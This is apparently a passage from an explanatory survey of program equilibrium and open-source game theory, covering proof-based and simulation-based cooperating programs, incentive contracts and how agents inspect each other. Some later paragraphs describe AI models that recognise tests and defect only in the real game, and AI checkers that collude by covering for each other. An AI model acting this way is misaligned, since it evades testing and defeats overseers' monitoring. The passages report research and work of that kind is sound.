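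If firm 1 rejects a cartel agreement without knowing firm 2's cost, it expects a profit of 196. If firm 2's contract offer has already revealed its cost, firm 1 earns about 128 by rejecting the agreement when firm 2's cost is low and 256 when it is high, or about 192 on average. Rejection is then less profitable, so firm 1 will accept a slightly worse agreement. Celik and Peters show that such signals allow some outcomes that a designer could not achieve if, like the firms, the designer could not punish refusals.

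### Revealing information only to a committed partner

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) let a player's device make disclosure of that player's private information depend on the other players' devices. Disclosure must be verifiable, so a player can withhold information but not lie about it.

The main example is a dispute over territory. Country 2 may be militarily strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 doesn't know how strong Country 2 is or where the weak point is. Inspectors who checked Country 2's strength would also discover where the weak point is.

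For example, suppose a strong country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4. The territory is worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers a share of 0.3, which is what a weak country would expect from war. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it rejects the offer and they fight, and country 1 gets 0.1 on average.

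A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in and receive an offer of 0.7. But country 1 would then attack the weak point. If the attack reduced country 2's payoff by 0.2, country 2 would end up with 0.5 and would have done better to fight.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device has committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 and country 1 gets 0.2, so both do better than in a war. A weak country 2 would also like 0.8, but the inspectors would find that it is weak, so it gets 0.4. That is more than the 0.3 it would otherwise be offered, so country 1 does not gain when country 2 is weak.

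Because players cannot fake the information, the agreement doesn't have to be incentive compatible in Forges's sense. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support every feasible payoff that is individually rational given what each player knows. If a player deviates, the other devices punish that player without disclosing anything to them. Row lacked this protection in the example with games A and B, where Column could read Row's contract before deciding what to do.

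Unconditional disclosure is often enough. If country 2 had no weak point, it would prove its strength whenever it was strong, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. The same would be true if inspectors could check the army without finding the weak point. Conditional disclosure becomes necessary when useful information cannot be separated from dangerous information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could face this problem if they could only prove something about themselves by sharing their source code or all the parameters of a neural network.

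## What happens when the same commitment is written differently

Suppose Row and Column agree to submit the exact-copy program, which cooperates only with an opponent whose text is identical to its own. Row's programmer stores the opponent's text in a variable named `other`, while Column's programmer names it `rival`. The programs are otherwise the same, but because their texts differ, both defect. Each player gets 1 instead of 3, even though both kept the agreement.

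A syntactic variation is a difference in the wording of a program or contract that doesn't change what it does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect even if the only difference is an added comment, which the computer ignores.

Such a mismatch prevents the players from cooperating but doesn't expose them to exploitation, because an exact-copy program never cooperates with a defector. The mismatch is hard to correct without talking, however. Either player could restore cooperation by switching to the other's text, but if both switch at once, their texts still differ and they defect again.

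### Contracts and the courts that read them

A pay rule tied to outcomes has the same effect when it is reworded. The invented rule used earlier pays a delegate 2 cents if the principal earns $3, 1 cent if the principal earns $1, and nothing otherwise. Column's principal could translate it into French or reverse the order of the clauses, and the delegates would still have the same reasons to cooperate. The two delegates' wages don't have to match either. If Column's contract paid 8 cents and 5 cents instead, Column's delegate would still want to do whatever Row's delegate does.

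A court that can look past a difference in wording can also misread a contract. Suppose it takes "earns $3" to mean "earns at least $3". A delegate who is sure that the other side will cooperate then gets 2 cents either way, since defecting brings the principal $5. The misreading turns the rule into a target contract, which gives the delegate no positive reason to cooperate. But if there is some chance that the court will read the rule as intended, defecting pays the delegate less on average than cooperating, so the delegate still cooperates. The incentive weakens gradually as a misreading becomes more likely, whereas one changed letter makes an exact-copy program defect.

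Contracts that refer to each other's wording lose this advantage. One contract described earlier rewards a delegate for cooperating only if the other delegate's contract has "the same wording". If one lawyer writes "shall earn" where the other wrote "earns", a court that applies the clause literally must reward both delegates for defecting. A more generous court might decide that the two contracts mean the same thing, but the delegates would have to predict its decision.

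The contracts of Peters and Szentes are just as fragile, because rewording a contract changes its code. The numbering scheme matters too. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two exact-copy programs would defect against each other if their programmers had used different schemes.

### Comparing what programs do

A program could carry a list of acceptable texts instead of just its own. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would have to draw up the list in advance and make sure every program on it cooperates in return. A program could also delete comments and rename variables in a standard way before comparing. That would fix the mismatch between the variable names `other` and `rival`, but it wouldn't match a program that tests whether the texts differ and lists the two actions in the opposite order.

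Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, consider comparing what the programs do. Since no program can do this for every possible opponent, they have each program check only whether the other will cooperate with it. They propose doing this by model checking, a technique engineers use to test automatically whether a system satisfies a condition stated in logic.

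In their model, a strategy is a decision tree with a condition on each branch. The conditions can refer to what other players have done, are doing or will do. An outcome is "coherent" if it meets the condition for every action in it. Suppose Row's condition for cooperating is "Column cooperates", while Column's is "it is not the case that Row fails to cooperate". The difference in wording has no effect, and mutual cooperation is coherent.

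Mutual defection is also a coherent outcome, as with any two promises to match each other's action, and some pairs of conditions have no coherent outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But a machine that runs the programs has to produce some action, and Barasz and colleagues reject the approach because it doesn't always determine which one.

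Van der Hoek and colleagues also try the condition "if I cooperate, the other player does too", and say that mutual defection remains coherent when both players use it. Their own definitions rule this out. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a player who defects makes the condition true and should have cooperated. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only coherent outcome when both players use the condition. Against an unconditional defector, the same condition leaves no coherent outcome, because Row should cooperate if Row defects and defect if Row cooperates.

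### Programs that look for a proof

A proof-based program avoids the ambiguity by acting on what it can prove. Barasz and colleagues call theirs FairBot:

```
IF there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The proof must follow from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can also describe programs, because programs can be encoded as numbers, called Gödel codes. If everything provable from the axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

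The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems circular. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. Around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

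In fact the programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem applies to any set of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic:

> If the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

If the axioms prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if it is provable, then they also prove P. This doesn't help with most statements, because the axioms don't prove □P → P unless they already prove P. But □P → P follows directly from FairBot's code, because FairBot's twin cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot will cooperate.

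Vladimir Slepnev first used the theorem this way in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give an argument that also works when the two programs have different texts. Let A be the statement that Row's program cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's program cooperates with Row's.

1. Column's program cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. Row's program cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A.
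2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. It follows that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Each program finds the half it needs, and both cooperate.

Only step 1 mentions the programs, and it relies on what they do, not on how they are written. The players can therefore use different variable names or even different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as these have enough in common to support the argument.

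The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the programs avoid the circularity. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then C". Suppose Ψ had a proof. That proof could be verified from the axioms and used to deduce C, so C would have a proof too. The programs would find the proof of C and cooperate, making C true. So if Ψ has a proof, then C is true. This is the statement Ψ itself, so the argument proves Ψ, and C follows.

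The same reasoning doesn't produce mutual defection, because FairBot doesn't look for proofs of defection. Critch and colleagues also study a program that does, called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that they will. This happens even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates by default.

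The method also works for programs that randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time, and 81% if their random choices are independent.

### The limit on the length of a proof

FairBot needs a limit on the length of the proofs it checks to ensure that it always stops. Critch and colleagues set the limit at *k* characters and call the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

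The limit affects what the programs do. If *k* is 10, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, since no proof that the program defects fits into ten characters. If *k* is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. Similarly, DUPOC with a very small *k* defects against everyone.

Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every sufficiently large *k*, if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then P(*k*) is true. Then for every sufficiently large *k*, such a proof exists. Two DUPOC programs with a large enough *k* therefore cooperate, although the theorem doesn't give a value of *k* that is large enough.

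The search could take an extremely long time. Critch and colleagues describe each program as checking every possible string in alphabetical order, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They reply that the order makes no difference to the theorem, and that if both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so a search tuned to a few expected opponents may be slow against others. A player could perhaps speed up the search by publishing a proof along with the program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

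Wording also still matters, though less, because two programs that do the same thing can require proofs of very different lengths. DUPOC defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

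Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. If this symmetry made them choose opposite actions, DUPOC would have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging the words in the programs does not exchange them in the software that checks proofs, so one program's search for a proof might succeed where the mirror-image search fails.

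Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms establish that one action has the code 0 and the other the code 1, but don't specify which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

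DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. In this system, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must fail. By default, DupocBot then defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's player gets 5 and CupodBot's gets 0, whatever the length limit.

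The proof depends on the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their system. It doesn't cover every proof system that the original problem allowed.

They also wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The results depend on ten definitions, so readers who trust Lean and the logic library it draws on can check those definitions instead of reading all the code.

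The work also exposed a mistake in an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The example is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They said that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. But a proof of the statement would make the program defect, and defecting makes the statement true because its "if" part is then false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so with a large enough limit on proof length, the program defects against everyone.

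Other outcomes are still unknown, because they depend on whether one program can prove that another's search fails. Such a proof can take more characters than the search allows. To show why, Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that looks for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The search cannot succeed, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proof false. So the program defects, but no proof of this fits within the length limit, or the program would have found it.

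DupocBot may treat two equivalent programs differently, even when both look harmless. For example, one program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's text matches CupodBot's. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove that within its limit. If it can, both cooperate, and if not, DupocBot defects. A program that compared the two texts directly would do the same job and should be easy to analyse.

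### Running the other program

A simulation-based program runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. Howard had set this idea aside because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small random chance of stopping, ε:

```
With probability ε, cooperate
Otherwise, run the other program against me and copy its action
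```

Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts a run of the other program. The expected number of runs, *N*, satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − ε)*N*, so *N* = 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, Row's program leads to ten runs on average, including its own, and to more than 50 only about once in 200 times. Column's program starts a separate chain of the same average length. The last program in each chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

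The two programs can have different texts and even different values of ε, but ε can't be too large. If Column submits the program and Row submits "always defect", Column cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies Row's defection. Row then gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 if ε is greater than 1/2.

A program that defects only occasionally is a greater threat. Suppose Row's program defects with a small probability *d*, independently in each run. When Row defects in the game itself, Column almost always cooperates, so Row gains 2 each time, or 2*d* on average. Column's program copies a different run of Row's program, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, almost always when Row is cooperating. Row loses 3 each time this happens, or 3(1 − ε)*d* on average. Row therefore gains overall if 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), which means ε is above 1/3.

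The full calculation confirms that this is the right limit. If Row's program cooperates with probability *q*, Column's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and Row's average payoff is:

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²

This equals 3 when *q* is 1. If ε is at most 1/3, no other value of *q* does better. If ε is 0.4, always defecting earns Row 2.6, but cooperating five times in six earns about 3.02.

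*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version of the game in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and ε can then be as high as 2/3. If that payoff rises to 6 and the others stay as in the running game, no positive ε works, because occasional defection gains 3*d* and loses only 3(1 − ε)*d*. The exact-copy program still supports cooperation in that case because it defects against the deviating program every time.

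A low ε also limits how much the program loses by cooperating with defectors. Against an unconditional defector it earns 1 − ε on average, because it sometimes cooperates and gets 0. With ε at 0.05 it earns 0.95, but it needs 20 runs on average when it plays another program of the same type. These runs usually take far less computation than a search through all possible proofs, and the method works even if the opponent is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

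### What simulation can and cannot support

With three players, the simple design may never finish running. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2.

Cooper and colleagues fix this by turning the simulation into an imaginary repeated game. Each program first draws a random round number. If it draws the first round, it acts immediately. If it draws a later round, it runs all the programs as they would behave in each earlier round, records their actions, and responds to the whole record. Since every simulated program is in an earlier round, the process has to stop. The number of runs can still grow so fast that the expected running time is infinite, but storing and reusing each result keeps the time manageable.

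If the programs share a source of random numbers, this design can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their minmax payoff. The shared numbers also let players take turns at random, so in the fight-or-relinquish game they can get 5 each. If a program uses private random numbers to defect occasionally, the others can detect that it used them and punish it. Cooperation therefore survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the temptation is 6.

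Without shared random numbers, the result holds for games in which each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The earlier three-player game is one of these. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, player 2 gains 5*q*. Players 1 and 3 each detect this with a probability of at least *q*(1 − ε), and each reduces player 2's payoff by 3 when they do, so defecting leaves player 2 worse off if ε is below 1/6.

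In other games, a program may need to run its opponent more than once. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then has $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. Player 2 does best to keep everything a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of $2. If player 1's program instead runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4, player 2 can't gain by sometimes keeping everything. These runs finish because player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone. If both programs ran each other twice, they might never finish.

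Simulation-based programs cannot reach some outcomes without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, but only two can do so, and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split that leaves each pirate with 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

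Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time, arranged so that each opponent's simulations show either constant defection or none. Under the round-based design, each of the other pirates detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time. Because they draw separate random numbers, both detect it only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both of which are more than it would get by cooperating.

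Cooper and colleagues prove that more elaborate simulations can't sustain the agreement either, as long as the programs don't punish each other by never halting. Exact-copy programs can sustain it, because they detect any deviation with certainty. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared random numbers.

### Whether different repairs work together

Oesterheld shows that a proof-based program and a simulation-based one cooperate with each other. If they didn't, tolerating different variable names would be of little use. The simulation-based program is written to cooperate if the proof-based one does, because it either cooperates outright or copies the other program's cooperation. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the simulation-based one will. A proof that the simulation-based program cooperates would therefore make both programs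 cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Oesterheld also includes a proof-based program that needs to prove only "if I cooperate, the other program will too". It cooperates with both of the others and with copies of itself. In the running game, any two of these three programs form an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. An exact-copy program defects against all three, so the proof-based programs defect in return, and the simulation-based program cooperates with it only with probability ε.

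A remaining objection is that these programs also cooperate with opponents that would cooperate no matter what. FairBot earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could have earned 5 by defecting, which Barasz and colleagues consider a serious fault. They imagine a person with a cold who wonders whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This could be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return.

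In a population where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as FairBots, so they can become common over time. Defectors can then exploit them. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, where more successful programs spread, DupocBot usually ended up sharing the population with unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues suggest that a program that exploited unconditional cooperators could drive them out, making it harder for defectors to survive.

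Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. However, no program is best against every opponent. For example, a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with defectors would defect against PrudentBot.

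PrudentBot's second test is also a problem for simulation-based programs, because they cooperate with probability ε even against a defector. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect against a defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot has to accept an opponent that defects against defectors only 90% of the time.

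Limiting the length of proofs creates a further difficulty for PrudentBot. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search will fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because it can't prove its own consistency, so the original PrudentBot uses a stronger set of axioms for the second test. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that uses the same axioms and length limit for both tests. Whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs have to be.

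## What inspection must establish before agents can do without an enforcer

Since programs can cooperate after reading each other's code, agents that can inspect each other might not need a court. A court deters cheating by punishing it afterwards. An agent that reads the other's code can detect planned cheating before acting and protect itself by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, a player who submits a defecting program then gets 1 instead of 3, so neither player gains by cheating and a court would have nothing to punish.

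This argument requires a machine that runs the code as submitted. It also assumes that a reader can tell from the code how the other side will act, that the players choose programs that recognise each other, and that what they can see of each other is enough to rule out cheating.

How plausible these are depends on the agents. The easiest case is two short scripts. A harder one, from Critch and colleagues, is two companies that read each other's bylaws. The hardest is two neural networks whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network does, and they are very hard for people to interpret.

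### Telling from the code how the other side will act

Anyone who reads the exact-copy program can see what it will do. But no programmer wrote a neural network's weights, so a player can read all of them without learning whether the network will cooperate.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a network performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports the strongest results for narrow behaviours, such as continuing a repeated pattern. It describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its behaviour, but does not consider the obstacles fundamental. Another approach is to have one AI system read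 another's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a language model that is given a network's weights as text and cannot run the network, a task it compares to reading a program.

An agent doesn't have to understand every program, because it can defect against those it doesn't understand. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, does not reward "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse. Agents that want cooperation therefore have a reason to be readable. This works well for scripts, and a company can simplify its bylaws. The owner of a neural network cannot rewrite its weights in plain language, but could let a short script decide whether to cooperate. The problem then reduces to the case of two scripts, provided that the network cannot override its script.

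Critch and colleagues also suggest that the agents may not need formal proofs. Their results require a reasoner that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues expect generally intelligent systems to have these abilities. Oesterheld was more cautious when he spoke to Filan, questioning which programs one can prove things about in practice. He and Filan both treated the proofs as a rough model of agents with good beliefs about each other. But good beliefs protect an agent less than proofs do, since a player who is right 95% of the time can still cooperate with a defector.

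An incentive contract requires less understanding of the delegate. The other side only has to know that the delegate will do whatever pays best. A delegate with private motives may not, but the principal can allow for them with a larger reward. Suppose a delegate would give up 50 cents for the pleasure of beating a cooperator. A reward of 2 cents for mutual cooperation won't stop this delegate from defecting, but a reward of $1 will. Since mutual cooperation raises each principal's earnings from $1 to $3, a principal could pay almost $2 and still gain. Reading code offers no such safety margin, because a program may defect through the one part that the reader has misunderstood.

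### Agreeing on programs that recognise each other

Oesterheld told Filan that programmers who want to cooperate are especially likely to write programs whose texts don't match if they work independently, at different times, and their programs do much more than play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to write the exact-copy program and each player picks one at random. The texts match one time in ten, so each player gets 1.2 on average, barely more than they would get without programs.

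The simplest solution is for the players to agree beforehand on a particular exact-copy program. Once each expects the other to submit it, neither gains by submitting anything else. In the original game, promising to cooperate achieves nothing because each player would rather break the promise.

If the players cannot talk, they can use programs that recognise a wider range of opponents. One such program, DUPOC, cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards cooperation that is easy to verify. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes this as a principle of fairness that many pairs of programs can share. The players then need to agree only on the principle. Oesterheld showed that DUPOC also cooperates with simulation-based programs.

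Two well-meaning companies could still choose the wrong policy. Critch and colleagues consider institutions that resemble CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such companies might cooperate for years because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then showed each other how they work, each might conclude that the other was about to defect, and both would defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt a DUPOC-like policy before they reveal how they work.

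A program can check whether two networks have identical weights by comparing the files, but it must also compare their instructions, because a network's action depends on both. Two companies could run copies of the same model, with one telling its copy to cooperate and the other telling its copy to win by any means.

Mutual recognition can also benefit a small group at everyone else's expense. Filan entered a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, in which each person could submit up to three short programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, and then bet on the third.

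In some games, the players have to agree on more than the programs. In the fight-or-relinquish game, a shared coin toss gives each player 5 on average. If each program uses a different public source of random numbers, they both fight a quarter of the time and both relinquish a quarter of the time, and each player's average falls to 3. The players must also decide how to respond to small departures from an agreement. An opponent who cooperates 95% of the time leaves a full cooperator with 2.85 instead of 3. If a program tolerates this, other players have a reason to defect occasionally too, but a program that responds by always defecting may lose the whole gain from cooperation. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory gives no clear answer to how severe the punishment should be.

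Contracts still require coordination. Both principals have to choose contracts that reward cooperation, and under the invented pay rule described earlier, the delegates must also expect each other to cooperate.

### Whether the visible part is enough

A player may understand everything they can see of an opponent's program and still miss something important. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomizes, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the base game without programs.

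Suppose both programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row substitutes one that defects but looks the same to Column's program. Column's program still cooperates, so Row gets 5, which is more than it gets from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

Black-box testing shows Column only how Row's program responds to certain inputs, so Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters Row only if the program cannot distinguish the tests from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to evaluation awareness in AI systems, where a model may recognise that it is being tested. Interpretability has a similar limit. A mechanistic explanation that fits the test cases may not fit the game because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, such explanations apply only to a particular behaviour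 and range of examples.

With open weights, Column can run Row's network on exactly the input the network will receive in the game, as simulation-based programs do. This removes the difference between test and game if Column can reproduce everything the network receives. A network with internet access or a memory of earlier events might still be able to distinguish the game from a test.

Bylaws alone are a poor guide to what a company will do, because managers can ignore them. Critch and colleagues therefore imagine inspecting each company's policies, culture and personnel. If the inspection shows that each company will cooperate once it knows the other will, the companies can sign a "cooperative affidavit", which predicts that both will cooperate and includes the inspection records as evidence. Each company reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates, which makes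 the prediction true.

This argument is circular in the same way as the one that makes two DUPOC programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a proof of Löb's theorem with the same structure exists, which would support the analogy. They stress that the affidavit is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. The companies may not need a court to settle disputes between them, but each still has to make its managers follow company policy, perhaps by threatening to dismiss them.

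Inspection can deter cheating by catching half of all defecting programs, provided that the other side then defects too. The same threshold applies to secretly replaced programs. If each inspection also mistakes a cooperative program for a defector 10% of the time, mutual cooperation is worth only 2.89 on average, and inspection must catch about 53% of defecting programs. The corresponding figure for a court that awards expectation damages is 77%.

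Critch and colleagues argue that inspection may not require more openness than game theory already assumes. To play a Nash equilibrium in a single game, each player usually needs some reason to believe that the other will play their part. Players who understand each other that well could use the same understanding to reveal binding plans. This argument is weak for the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best to defect whatever the other does. It applies better to delegates under the invented pay rule, who must predict each other.

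Incentive contracts also depend on information about what the other side does, but that information can arrive after the game. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds to what the outcome already reveals about the worker's action.

### When a program has only a belief about its opponent

Most real agents are partially transparent. Someone might be able to query a model without seeing its weights, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent could have submitted, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each actual program produces. The belief identifies the opponent with certainty when transparency is full,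 and is the same for every opponent when there is no transparency.

A program acts on a belief by adding up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution level. Suppose the belief gives a 70% chance that the opponent is a copy of DUPOC and a 30% chance that it always defects. A DUPOC program with a caution level of 0.6 cooperates, and one with a level of 0.8 defects. The less cautious program loses DUPOC's usual protection, because the opponent may be the defector.

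The model was tested with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The other four decide by running the opponent against test programs. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1.

The experiment used two kinds of belief, one in which programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart and one in which programs with similar code are. The transparency level, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

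For each combination of transparency and caution, Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs become more common. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
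| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of transparency, where they keep cycling and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, even with full transparency.

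The pattern fits the idea that players must be able to detect cheating before they can deter it. But the exact thresholds can't be used to estimate how much transparency real agents need, because they depend on a library of only eight programs. A player who could write any program might find one that looks cooperative but defects.

The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. In both versions, the belief always gives the highest probability to the opponent's actual program, so a program that responded only to the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any transparency level above zero. The eight programs fail to cooperate at low transparency because they also take all the less likely candidates into account.

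The results also assume that DUPOC cannot prove, within its length limit, that another program's search fails. Whether it can is an open question. If DUPOC can prove this, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at intermediate transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with cooperation that people want to prevent. If AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, cooperation between them may mean covering up for each other. A designer could then try to reduce what the agents know about one another.

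### Paying a delegate that has no use for money

Incentive contracts depend on the delegate wanting to be paid, as a manager does. A script does not want to be paid, and its code already determines what it will do, so a contract that promised the exact-copy program 2 cents for cooperating would have no effect.

The money could instead go to a software company that runs a neural network on Row's behalf and earns a fee that depends on the result. The company is then the delegate and the network is its tool. The contract works as before if the company can control the network. But Column must believe that the company knows how to make its network cooperate, which brings back part of the inspection problem.

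Row could also make the pay rule the network's objective, so that the network tries to maximize the delegate's wage as a score. A court then has no payment to enforce, so Column has to check that the network pursues this score and will do so in the game. Asking the network is not enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour can sound plausible without matching its internal computation.

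For software, an incentive contract becomes part of the program, so the other side has to inspect it like any other code. The contract may be harder to assess than a program that cooperates with its own copies, because even if Column is sure that Row's network maximizes the score, the network will cooperate only if it predicts that Column's side will cooperate.

### Using a contract to back up the code

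Inspection and enforcement can make up for each other's weaknesses. The players could sign a contract that penalizes anyone who shows one program and runs another. If a fake program fools the other side three-quarters of the time, submitting it earns 4 on average, compared with 3 for honesty. An expected penalty of 1 removes that gain, while enforcing a simple promise to cooperate requires an expected penalty of 2.

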